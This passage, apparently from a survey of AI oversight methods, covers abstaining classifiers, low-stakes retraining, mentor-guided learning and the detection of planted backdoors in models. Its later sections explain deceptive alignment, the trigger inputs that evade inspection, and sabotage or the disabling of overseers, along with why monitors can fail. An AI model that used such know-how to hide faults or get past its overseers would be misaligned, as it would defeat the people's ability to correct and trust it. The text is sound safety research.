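The same paper shows that a learner can avoid this difficulty for halfspaces if it can choose inputs and ask for their correct answers before the new inputs arrive. It can then learn quickly, whatever the old distribution is. An auditor could similarly invent unusual invoices and ask the finance department how to treat them, if the department knows.

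The other paper, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026), speeds up PQ learning when the old inputs have a known, regular distribution. The method repeatedly looks for regions where inputs that the classifier treats in a particular way have become much more common, and rejects those regions. For DNFs with $s$ parts and $d$ yes-or-no features, the exponent of $d$ in the running time falls from roughly $\sqrt{s}$ to $(\log s)^2$, so PQ learning is now nearly as fast as the classic methods for learning without a shift. That is a big theoretical improvement, but the exponent is still very high when $s$ is large, and real invoices don't follow a uniform distribution.

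### Stopping in the middle of a task

An agent usually takes many actions in a row, and each one affects the situation it faces next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to agents that learn by imitating an expert. The learner gets recordings of the expert's situations and actions in the old setting, but only of the expert's situations in the new one.

The SeqRejectron algorithm chooses one policy that matches all the recorded actions and a small group of rival policies that also match them. The agent follows the first policy until any rival would act differently, then stops. For policies that make no random choices, the rate of stopping in the old setting and the extra cost before stopping in the new one both shrink as recordings accumulate. The number of recordings needed doesn't grow with the number of steps in the task if the total cost of a run has a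 fixed limit and the class of policies doesn't grow with the task.

The researchers tested an approximate version in five simulated environments, with the expert taking over whenever the agent stopped. When they made a pendulum 40% heavier, this arrangement closed 99.8% of the performance gap between an agent that never stops and the expert. When they weakened the motors of a walking robot, it closed 51%. In the old settings, the agent stopped in 1.6% to 6.2% of runs. But when they gave the walking robot a single shove at the start, the method closed none of the gap, because the later situations resembled familiar ones and the policies didn't disagree.

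Goel and colleagues acknowledge that recordings of the expert in the new setting may not exist before deployment, and that a large shift could make the agent stop in nearly every run. They also assume that the expert can take over at any moment without penalty, which doesn't hold for a person who has to take the wheel in the middle of a skid.

### When the assumptions fail

PQ learning does not protect against concept shift. If the company lowered its approval limit, the overseer would keep approving payments it should now hold, with no reason to abstain.

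The overseer can judge wrongly instead of abstaining if the correct rule is outside the known class. Suppose that bills above 0.9 don't need a manager's approval because the board has already approved them. The correct rule then has two thresholds, and an overseer that considers only single thresholds will confidently hold a bill of 0.95 that the agent should pay. If its class had included rules with two thresholds, it would have abstained. A broader class protects better against such mistakes, but its rules agree about fewer new inputs, so the overseer abstains more often.

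For large neural networks this trade-off is severe. Their VC dimension is typically at least comparable to their number of parameters, so the formula for $\epsilon^*$ gives a useful limit only with an enormous number of examples. A large enough network may also be able to agree with $h$ on every old example while disagreeing on nearly every new one, and Rejectron would then reject almost everything. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) lists the lack of any control on overfitting as the most significant obstacle to using Rejectron in practice. Each search also uses about $n^2$ examples, because the algorithm copies every old example more than $n$ times to make the penalty for disagreeing on it prohibitive.

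The Detectron, an alternative to Rejectron, trains networks in the usual way to agree with the original model on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. It then repeats the procedure with unseen inputs from the old conditions in place of the new ones. Much more disagreement on the new inputs is evidence of a harmful shift. In tests on images and tables of data, the Detectron detected shifts better than existing methods, particularly when it had few new inputs, sometimes only ten. It is useful for detecting harmful shifts, but it doesn't provide Rejectron's guarantee because it relies on ordinary training to exclude strange rival models.

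Even a suitable class may contain no perfect rule. If the best rule in it is wrong 2% of the time in both old and new conditions, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can guarantee both an error rate below 5% on new inputs and a rejection rate below 5% on old ones (the general limit is $\sqrt{\eta/8}$ for an error rate of $\eta$). Learners that accept or reject whole batches face a similar problem, and their usual guarantee would allow an error rate of about 6% in this case. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) reduces this to about 4%. Its method compares the learner's answers on the new inputs with those of every rule in the class, and allows the learner to disagree with each rule only about as often as that rule was wrong on the old examples. The 4% is $\lambda$ from the domain-adaptation bound, which nobody can generally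 estimate without correct answers from the new conditions. An overseer can therefore accept a batch without knowing how high its error rate might be.

The old answers might also come from people whose judgement is biased. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies a system that learns from human comparisons between answers, which are misleading in a fraction $a$ of situations. There are two possible worlds, which differ in which answers are better in those situations. For any learner that makes $n$ comparisons, the expected loss in at least one world is at least

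$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n a \kappa},$$

where $\gamma$ is the loss from choosing the wrong world and $\kappa$ measures how much each comparison reveals. Gaikwad then shows that the learner can make the loss as small as it likes if an oracle tells it which situations are unreliable, because it can concentrate its questions there.

The lower bound falls towards zero as $n$ grows, so it shows only that learning requires data, not that the oracle reduces the amount needed. If 5% of situations are unreliable and the comparisons there split 60 to 40, a learner without the oracle needs at least about 800 comparisons to reduce the loss to 1% of $\gamma$. Gaikwad's method with the oracle may need about 4,600.

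A more basic problem is that the comparisons, if their definition is taken literally, look the same in both worlds. They favour the better answer 60% of the time in one world and 40% of the time in the other. But the better answer in one world is the worse answer in the other, so the same answer wins 60% of the time in both. The learner therefore could not work out which world it is in from any number of comparisons, even with the oracle. Knowing which situations are unreliable would still help an overseer that may abstain, because it could pass those cases to someone with other evidence.

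### Which impossibility claims survive

PQ learning shows that an overseer can have a reliable error rate under any covariate shift if it may decline to judge. Rejectron achieves this for every class with a finite VC dimension, given enough labelled training examples, enough unlabelled test examples and enough time to search. Goldwasser and colleagues say that nobody had previously proved such a guarantee, even for rules as simple as an interval on a line.

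The domain-adaptation theorems still hold for an overseer that must answer every time, which is why abstention is necessary. Marcus Arvan's argument that infinitely many rules fit any finite evidence also still applies, in a changed form. If the class includes every possible rule, even "pay honest bills until 1 January and fraudulent ones afterwards", its VC dimension is infinite and the old cases can't determine which bills to pay in January. A cautious overseer would then have to abstain on every new case. To do better, it needs a reason to exclude the strange rules from the class, and PQ learning doesn't provide one.

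PQ learning doesn't directly contradict Agarwal's claim that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable, because that claim is about certifying a system. But PQ learning does show how much an overseer can achieve if it gives up full completeness and may reject good payments in proportion to how much conditions have changed. PQ learning also doesn't certify a system permanently, because the overseer needs fresh samples whenever conditions change again.

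PQ learning also leaves a small error rate among the inputs the overseer accepts, which may be too high where a single mistake could do irreversible harm.

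## Does retraining as conditions change remove the problem?

An overseer that keeps collecting new samples can also use them to retrain the system. If the company retrains its invoice agent every week, it can use the strange invoices from one week as training examples for the next. In 2021, Paul Christiano argued that developers who do this can stop worrying about distribution shift, as long as no small set of decisions matters much.

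### Christiano's low-stakes argument

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to retrain it. This condition restricts the situation rather than the AI system's objectives, which may be bad at the start. But the system must be unable to do serious damage, or interfere with its own retraining, before the next correction.

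The maximum harm per decision, $\rho$, is the most that one decision can cost compared with the best alternative, counting all its later consequences. The retraining delay, $k$, is the number of decisions that pass before developers can retrain the system on the result of a given one. $T$ is the total number of decisions. Regret is the total loss compared with an ideal system, and Christiano's target is to keep it, up to a constant factor, within

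$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

The average loss per decision is then at most about $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which falls towards zero as $T$ grows.

Suppose $\rho$ is 1 and $k$ is 1,000, and ignore the constant. After a million decisions the bound is 1 per decision, which is useless because the loss on a decision can never exceed 1. The bound falls to 0.1 after $10^8$ decisions and 0.01 after $10^{10}$. A company with a million invoices a year would wait a century for the bound to reach 0.1. If it retrained the agent after every ten invoices instead of every 1,000, the bound would reach 0.01 within a year.

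### Why the loss stays small

The argument starts by splitting the total loss into single decisions. Let $V_t$ be the expected value of the outcome if the real system makes the first $t$ decisions and an ideal system makes all the later ones. $V_0$ is then the value with the ideal system throughout, and $V_T$ the value with the real one throughout. The regret is

$$V_0 - V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (V_{t-1} - V_t).$$

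The two values in each bracket differ only in which system makes decision $t$, so each bracket is the loss from one decision and is at most $\rho$.

The next step is to show that training keeps these losses small. Take the case where developers can retrain after every decision. They measure the loss and move the parameters a small step in the direction that would have reduced it. If the loss is a convex function of the parameters, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped and has no false bottoms, a standard theorem says that the total loss exceeds that of the best fixed parameters by at most

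$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2}.$$

Here $D$ is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, $G$ is the steepest slope of the loss, and $\eta$ is the step size. The first term is the regret from having to move to the best parameters, which is high if the steps are small. The second is the regret from adjusting too much to individual decisions, which is high if the steps are large. Setting $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$ balances the two terms and gives $DG\sqrt{T}$. Since $G$ is proportional to $\rho$, this is of order $\rho\sqrt{T}$. With a delay of $k$, developers could use $k$ learners in rotation, so that each learner's result arrives before its next turn. Their combined regret is of order $\rho\sqrt{kT}$, which is within Christiano's target.

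The proof makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, so it holds even if they change constantly or an adversary chooses them. The corrections contain the new answers, so the proof can also cover concept shift, which defeats an overseer that only abstains. However, the theorem compares the learner with the best *fixed* parameters. If the company lowers its approval limit in April, a fixed rule can be right in both March and April only if it takes the current limit as an input. Without that input, the agent would have to adjust to each new limit, and if the company changed the limit every week, the average loss might never become small.

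For neural networks, the case that matters most, the loss is not convex and nobody has proved a comparable bound. Christiano reasonably expects something similar to hold. He argues that if training fails to find the best parameters, this will hurt aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training can find. He also thought the experiments he knew of fitted this picture. His argument about training works better for competition between developers than for safety, since the best system that training can find might still be bad.

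Developers don't have to check every decision. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that if a learner gets the correct answer for a random fraction of its decisions, its total regret is at most the regret bound for that smaller number of decisions, divided by the fraction. Auditing 1% of decisions therefore makes a $\sqrt{T}$ bound only ten times larger ($100 \times \sqrt{T/100}$). The learner has to act before it finds out whether anyone will check the decision, which the company can arrange by choosing which payments to audit after the agent has made them. The audited payments are then real, so the agent has no artificial test to recognise.

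### When the training signal is wrong

All of this assumes that the developers can measure the loss. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) works out what happens if they can measure it only imperfectly. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does safety research in an offline datacentre. AI debaters argue over whether each of its answers and actions is right, and developers retrain it on the results every $k$ steps. If a fully trained agent would still be wrong in a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases, the regret bound becomes

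$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T.$$

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so its contribution per decision never shrinks. With $\rho = 1$, $k = 1{,}000$ and an error rate of 1%, the bound per decision is 0.11 after $10^8$ decisions and 0.02 after $10^{10}$, and it never falls below 0.01.

A constant 1% loss might be acceptable if the errors were random, but a system with bad objectives could make them exactly where the signal can't detect them. The sketch therefore assumes that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. Its argument is that sabotaging a research paper would take more bad actions than the agent could get away with, and that resetting the datacentre after each paper stops errors from building up. A low average error rate is not quite enough to rule out sabotage, because if the agent takes 1,000 actions for each of 100 papers, a 1% error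 rate allows 1,000 errors, which could all be in the same paper. Retraining would interrupt such a run of errors only if the signal detected some of them.

A simple example is the auditor who can't tell whether 80 hours of "architecture optimisation" were worth paying for. If she approves such bills, retraining on her approvals will teach the agent to keep paying them, and more frequent retraining will teach it faster. Christiano accepts this. He proposed the low-stakes setting to separate the problem of finding a good training signal from the problem of distribution shift, and he thinks the first problem would still be dangerous on its own, because AI systems could do enormous damage through thousands of small changes that people didn't understand.

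### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The bound is also uninformative if a single decision can outweigh all the others. Suppose the company makes $10^8$ payments worth at most 1 each, but the agent could lose all the money at once by giving a stranger control of the bank account. Then $\rho$ is $10^8$, and the bound on total loss is $10^8 \times 1{,}000 \times 10^4 = 10^{15}$, ten million times what the company has to lose.

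The company can lower $\rho$ by capping each payment, and it can hold payments overnight so that someone has a chance to cancel them, though both measures slow down the business. The debate sketch similarly suggests training research agents on candidate actions before they carry any out. But it concedes that the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

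Learning by trial and error can't replace that assumption. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate this with their "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes them in advance, so the agent has to guess, and if it guesses wrong it can never use what it learned. Some definitions of regret miss this failure because they compare the agent only with the best it could have done in the situations it reached. An agent in Hell then gets a perfect score, since all its actions there are equally bad. Christiano's definition avoids this because $\rho$ includes the later consequences of each decision.

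Being able to abstain helps, but only if some inputs are familiar. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining earns 0 and gives the agent no information. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. If extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that always follows the policy on its first input can have infinite expected regret.

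Suppose that every input is at distance $T$ from the familiar ones. In one world the policy always earns 1, and in another it earns $1 - LT$. If the agent never acts, it misses a total reward of $T$ in the first world. If it acts even once, it loses $LT - 1$ in the second. So no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret goes to zero. Liaw and Plaut have an algorithm that achieves this when all inputs come from one fixed distribution, and it acts only within a limited distance of the familiar inputs. However, a deployed system's inputs may not come from a fixed distribution.

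### Asking a mentor for help

An agent can learn about dangerous actions without trying them if it can ask someone who knows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the agent a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI doctor. When the agent asks, the mentor shows it the right action for the current situation, but the agent never learns how risky its own actions were.

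The goal is stricter than a low average loss, because even a small risk per decision adds up over many decisions. The agent's total risk beyond the mentor's must therefore go to zero as $T$ grows. The agent should also become self-sufficient, so the share of decisions on which it asks for help must go to zero.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume "local generalisation", meaning that using the mentor's advice for one situation in another at distance $r$ raises the chance of catastrophe by at most $Lr$. They first prove that, even under this assumption and with a perfectly safe mentor, an agent that asks the mentor about a vanishing share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

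The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and sets the safe action in each one independently, so advice about one section is useless in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million decisions and 1,000 questions, and $L$ is 1. The agent has to guess in at least 90% of the sections and is wrong in about half of those. Each wrong decision has an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but after about 450,000 of them the chance of having avoided catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

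The result reverses if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. A class with finite VC dimension is simple enough if no small set of situations is too likely to occur at any step. The distribution can still keep changing, even in response to the agent. If an adversary can choose the exact situations, the class has to meet a stricter condition, which even the class of simple threshold rules fails.

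The algorithm gives each candidate rule a weight and reduces the weights of rules that disagree with the mentor's answers. It uses these weights to propose an action, then looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took that action. If there is none, it asks for help. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check for similar situations limits how dangerous each one can be.

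The 2025 paper extends this to agents whose actions permanently change their situation and who also have a job to do. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help on a vanishing share of decisions. This answers the Heaven or Hell problem for an agent with a mentor, but the share can fall extremely slowly. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the share is proportional to

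$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}.$$

Ignoring constants, after $10^8$ decisions this is 1% for $n = 1$, 43% for $n = 10$ and 91% for $n = 100$. For $n = 10$, reaching 1% would take $10^{44}$ decisions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues think that giving the agent a set of examples at the start could improve the bounds significantly.

The agent also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar each situation is, which nobody knows how to do in general. For example, a usage report that the supplier wrote might look very similar to a signed delivery note. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor can't recognise a dangerous action. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid uses of AI for which no nearly safe mentor exists.

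### Dividing one large shift into many small ones

People may not be able to act as mentors for AI systems far more capable than they are. Some AI safety researchers hope to replace human mentors with a chain of AI systems, in which each generation helps to train and check a successor only slightly more capable than itself. The researchers argue that these small steps don't merely hide the large shift, because AI systems that do more work can also put more work into checking.

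Some evidence from much simpler systems suggests that retraining in small steps helps. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, trained a classifier to identify the gender of high-school seniors in photographs from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Retraining it directly on its own labels for the newest photographs raised its accuracy on them to 77%. Retraining it step by step through the years in between, using its own new labels at each step, raised it to 84%.

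Kumar and colleagues also constructed cases in which a perfect classifier falls to 0% accuracy after two small shifts. Retraining it on its own labels for the final data doesn't help, but retraining it after each shift can keep it perfect if data is unlimited and the classes are clearly separated. But if the classifier starts with some errors, its loss can roughly double every two steps in the worst case, so a loss of 1% can reach 50% after 14 steps.

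He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, found a smaller bound on the error under different assumptions, including that the classifier's output changes smoothly with its input. In their bound, the added error is roughly proportional to the total distance the data move, plus a small amount per step for learning from a finite sample. Too many steps can therefore increase the error, as can too few. Dividing a large shift into small steps doesn't remove the error that comes from the total distance.

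In both papers, each classifier learns from its predecessor's answers and never receives correct answers from outside. A chain of AI overseers would be in the same position on any work that people couldn't check. If people could still judge a random sample of the work at every step, errors would be much less likely to accumulate.

The simplest objection to the chain is that its failures compound. Suppose a trustworthy generation produces a trustworthy successor with probability 99%. After 20 generations, the chance that every step has worked is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. At 95% per step, it is about 36%. The calculation also assumes that the first generation is trustworthy, which somebody has to establish without help from the chain.

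The usual reply is that later generations can correct earlier failures. Let $q$ be the chance that a step breaks a trustworthy chain, and $r$ the chance that it repairs a broken one. Over many steps, the chance that the current generation is trustworthy approaches

$$\frac{r}{q+r}.$$

Suppose a trustworthy generation has a 5% chance of being followed by a broken one ($q$), and a broken generation has a 50% chance of being followed by a repaired one ($r$). The chance that the system is trustworthy after 20 steps is then 91%, compared with 36% without repairs. If $r$ is also 5%, the chance is 56%. So retraining solves the problem only if repairs are considerably more likely than new failures. That is plausible for ordinary mistakes that leave evidence behind, but much less plausible if an untrustworthy generation is trying to pass on its objectives, because it would be training and checking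 the generation that is supposed to repair the damage. Even a reliable repair may come too late if the broken generation has already done something irreversible.

Critics also doubt that the steps can all be small. Better methods for stopping a model from inventing facts may not help with flattery in its successor, and an overseer trained to check chatbots for offensive language may be poor at checking new medicines for harmful effects. What a system can do may also change abruptly. A slight increase in capability could give a system a real chance to disable its overseers, which no earlier generation would have had.

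Retraining removes the need to predict how conditions will change, but only where people can judge the system's work well enough to recognise bad outcomes and can tolerate the mistakes made before each correction. If a mistake would make further retraining impossible, overseers need a way to find the failure before the conditions that trigger it arise.

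## Can a hidden failure be caught when it is triggered?

An overseer can inspect the agent before the company uses it, or she can check each invoice as it arrives and try to tell whether it is a trigger, meaning an input or circumstance on which an otherwise well-behaved agent behaves badly. Take the agent that pays bills twice when they are above 40,000 dollars and arrive on a Friday. An overseer who inspects it in advance has to find that combination among all the possible ones. If she checks invoices as they arrive, she doesn't have to search, because the triggering bill will be among the ones she checks.

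Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant faults in a model that no efficient inspection in advance can detect. Ball and others proved in 2026 that, under similar assumptions, for some models no efficient external filter can catch all harmful inputs or outputs. An overseer with access to both the model and the input might do better, because the inspector has no particular input to examine and the filter works outside the model.

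### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025), turn this possibility into a game between an attacker and a defender. It concerns functions that give a yes-or-no answer to each input, such as "pay" or "hold", and goes as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class.
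2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger.
5. The defender has to accept the first pair and reject the second.

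The defender has white-box access to the function she receives and can draw random inputs and see its answers, but she never sees the other function. She can win half the time by guessing.

The order of the first three steps is essential. Suppose every function in the class holds exactly one invoice number and pays all the others. If the attacker could see the trigger first, say invoice 7,301, they could choose an original that holds 7,301 and an altered version that holds some other random number. Whichever function the defender received, it would almost always pay the invoice she was given, so she could only guess. In the actual game, the attacker has to choose the original before the trigger is picked at random. The original almost certainly pays the trigger, so the altered version has to hold it. The defender then wins nearly every time by rejecting any function that holds the invoice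 she was given.

The same problem arises whenever the attacker can choose the trigger freely. They can take two functions that differ on very few inputs, use one of those inputs as the trigger, and call either function the original. The defender cannot know which function they called the original.

### Why a rarer failure can be easier to detect

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is at least $1-15d\varepsilon$ and at most

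$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon,$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the measure of richness that also governs PQ learning. (If either number is below one half, one half replaces it.) Detection is therefore close to certain exactly when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$. If $d$ is 10 and the two functions disagree on one input in 100,000, the defender can win at least 99.85% of the time. If $d$ is 1,000 and they disagree on one in 1,000, she can hardly do better than guess.

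The defender's method explains why a rarer failure is easier to detect. She trains a fresh model on random inputs labeled with the answers of the function she received, a technique called distillation, and uses it to predict the answer for the input she is checking. She repeats this many times with new examples and rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the function's own answer.

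Each fresh model needs enough examples to learn the function's general behaviour, but few enough that they probably miss the places where $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. In the first case above, about 20,000 examples are suitable, with at most a 20% chance of including any such place. If they include none, the fresh model has learned only from answers that both functions share, so it predicts what the original would have done, with an average error rate of at most 0.05%. A majority vote among a few thousand fresh models makes the 20% risk unimportant.

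When disagreements are more common, the defender has to use smaller samples to avoid them, and the fresh models learn too little. No other method would work either, because a rich class may contain functions that give every possible combination of answers on many rare kinds of invoice. Changing the answer for one kind then produces another ordinary function, with no sign that it was altered.

For a neural network with a billion parameters, $d$ is around a billion, so a 99% guarantee would require the two functions to disagree on fewer than one input in 1.5 trillion. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit where Christiano and colleagues did this work, argues that hidden failures would be that rare because training would have exposed and removed any failure that was common compared with $1/d$. This assumes that developers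 use a number of training examples proportional to the number of parameters. Even then, with a billion examples, a failure on one input in ten billion has only about a 10% chance of appearing in training, yet it is still too common for the theorem to guarantee anything better than a guess.

### What a fast defender can do

The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time. If a fast algorithm can learn the class from random examples, the defender can use it instead, so efficiently learnable classes are also efficiently defendable.

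The result is negative for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates and can express about as much as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues consider circuits of polynomial size, whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. They assume that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible and that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. The attacker can then change a circuit's answer on a single input so that no fast defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger. A defender with unlimited time could very easily detect this change because $\varepsilon$ is so small, so the obstacle is computation rather than missing information. The theorem rules out any single fast method that works for all of these circuits, though particular circuits may still be easy to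 defend.

Some classes, such as decision trees, are easier to defend than to learn. In a decision tree, an input follows a path of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. The defender counts the different questions on the input's path and rejects the input if there are 17 or more. Each leaf with that many questions on its path receives at most one input in $2^{17}$, or about 131,000, so false alarms occur on less than 1% of random inputs.

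The defence also catches triggers. The original tree nearly always reaches its answer for the trigger in 16 questions or fewer. When it does, an altered tree that reached a different answer in 16 or fewer would have to disagree with the original on at least one input in $2^{32}$, about four billion. An attacker who may change the answer on no more than one input in ten billion therefore needs a longer path, which the defender will notice. Her check takes about as long as running the tree once. Nobody knows whether a fast algorithm can learn such trees from random examples alone.

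Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, meaning that it looks at how the function reaches its answer. They warn that such defences may need to be more sophisticated for other functions. Thomas Read found a logical formula that has a fault on a single input, even though every gate in the formula regularly receives every pattern of signals. Watching each gate for unusual patterns would therefore miss the fault, but rewriting the formula in an equivalent form would make the fault obvious. No one yet knows whether shallow circuits, which fast algorithms probably can't learn, are efficiently defendable.

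### From planted faults to deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study planted faults as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to protect a different objective. Here $f$ is a model that behaves well everywhere, $f^*$ is a deceptively aligned model, and the trigger is an input that shows that training is over. The training process corresponds to the attacker, although nobody intends any harm.

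They doubt that their first defence would carry over to deceptive alignment. It works because the trigger is chosen at random, so fresh random examples will probably miss it. In deceptive alignment, the trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is in training. Retraining from scratch could also produce another deceptively aligned model, for the same reasons as the first time. Other methods that favour "normal" functions may have the same weakness, because deceptive strategies could be among those that training naturally prefers.

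Distribution shift adds another difficulty because the theorem covers only triggers drawn at random from the old distribution. It gives no protection against a trigger that could never have occurred there. The first invoice from a computing supplier might be such a trigger.

The negative result may not carry over either. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, though Christiano and colleagues point out that trained networks are already informally obfuscated, since researchers struggle to work out what they compute. Developers can also record all of training, which gives them information that the defender in the game lacks. In the circuit proof, the attacker builds the original function from a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger. A training record might help in a similar way. ARC suggests studying versions of the game in which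 the defender can see the attacker's computations, but even under favourable assumptions, researchers would still have to prove that defence is possible.

### Removing a fault without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove planted faults from a model without first checking for them. It builds on a technique that computer scientists developed in the 1980s for getting correct answers out of a faulty program.

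Suppose a program for addition and subtraction gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 38 and 45, we can pick a random number, such as 17, and use the program three times:

- $38 + 17 = 55$
- $45 - 17 = 28$
- $55 + 28 = 83$.

All three steps are correct about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). If we repeat this with a few hundred different random numbers and take the most common answer, that answer will almost certainly be right, even if the program always gets $38 + 45$ wrong when we ask directly and we don't know which inputs are faulty.

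Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models whose correct answers follow a simple enough rule. When the rule is close to a linear function or a polynomial, they work out the answer for one input from the model's answers on several others. Each of those other inputs looks like an ordinary random input, so a fault that affects only particular inputs will rarely affect them. Averaging over inputs very close to the original would be less safe, because the attacker could have corrupted all of those too. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model. In both cases, the overseer needs only black-box access to the model.

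The repaired answers are guaranteed to be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not anyone planted a fault. This holds even if the attacker chooses which input to target, which would make the detection game hopeless. But the correct answers must follow a suitable kind of rule, and the overseer must know which kind. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no secure method can work for every distribution.

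This could help with part of the invoice agent's job. The total due on a usage bill is a linear function of the hours of each service, so an overseer could ask an agent with a hidden fault about randomised bills and recover the right total from its answers. No such rule determines whether 80 hours of "architecture optimisation" were worth paying for. Still, the result shows that it is sometimes possible to defend against a fault that nobody can detect.

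### Looking for unusual mechanisms

ARC has been looking for a more general version of the decision-tree defence. In mechanistic anomaly detection, an overseer collects cases where she trusts both a model's output and how the model produced it. She then flags any later case where the model produces its output in a different way, even if the output looks fine.

Dávid Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, illustrates the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. In every trusted case, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. One day the system steals the diamond and tampers with the cameras. They still show the diamond in place, but the explanation for the image is different from the usual one.

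The hope is that when different mechanisms can lead to the same result, an efficient algorithm can tell which one is at work. The circuit theorem shows that no efficient algorithm can do this for every model from the finished code alone. An algorithm that also has a record of training might be able to, but a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has managed to state this hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

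Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" one. They fitted detectors to the models' internal activity on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested the detectors on hard questions with new names of both kinds. The detectors therefore had to find anomalies under a distribution shift.

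The best detectors that used only trusted examples averaged an AUROC of about 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama (guessing scores 0.5). They usually did very well on arithmetic tasks. But when Llama judged the sentiment of a text, the average detector scored 0.53, even though the model had learned to treat the two groups of names differently. No detector worked for every model and task. In an earlier version of the test, with only one name of each kind, detectors generally did better, probably because they could recognise the name "Alice" without detecting anything about the model's reasoning. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful in low-stakes settings but are not ready for high-stakes ones.

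Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) had much better results with a different method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They make many small random changes to a model's parameters and record how well each changed version reproduces the original model's answer to a new input. They do the same for a set of trusted examples. If the model handles the new input with the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, the two records should rise and fall together. If it uses separate mechanisms, such as a planted trigger detector, the records should be largely unrelated.

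In language models with planted triggers, this method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test. One trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98 on this trigger, while the best of four methods that examine internal activity scored 0.76. The new method scored 1.00 on a model trained to disguise its internal activity, while the best alternative scored 0.91.

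These results make the idea look much more practical, but the models had learned to give a fixed, strange reply whenever they saw the trigger. A deceptively aligned model might use nearly all the same mechanisms for good and bad behaviour. The method also needs more computing than the alternatives, and it requires trusted examples whose mechanisms really are normal.

Even a good detector can produce too many false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 is a trigger, and a detector catches 95% of triggers but wrongly flags 5% of ordinary invoices. Among a million invoices, it would catch 95 of the 100 triggers and raise about 50,000 false alarms. A company couldn't treat each alarm as proof of fraud, but it could use a cheaper second check to sort through the flagged invoices or hold them for longer.

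### Matolcsi's objections to anomaly detection

Matolcsi expects harmless changes to cause many more false alarms. For example, if a thief attacks the vault with tiny robots and the guarding system defeats them with its own, the diamond is safe for a reason that never appeared in the trusted cases. Matolcsi suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill might set off the alarm, though other ARC researchers expect it would take something stranger. Keenan and colleagues give some support to this worry, since their method also separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The first honest invoice from a computing supplier might look as anomalous as a fraudulent one.

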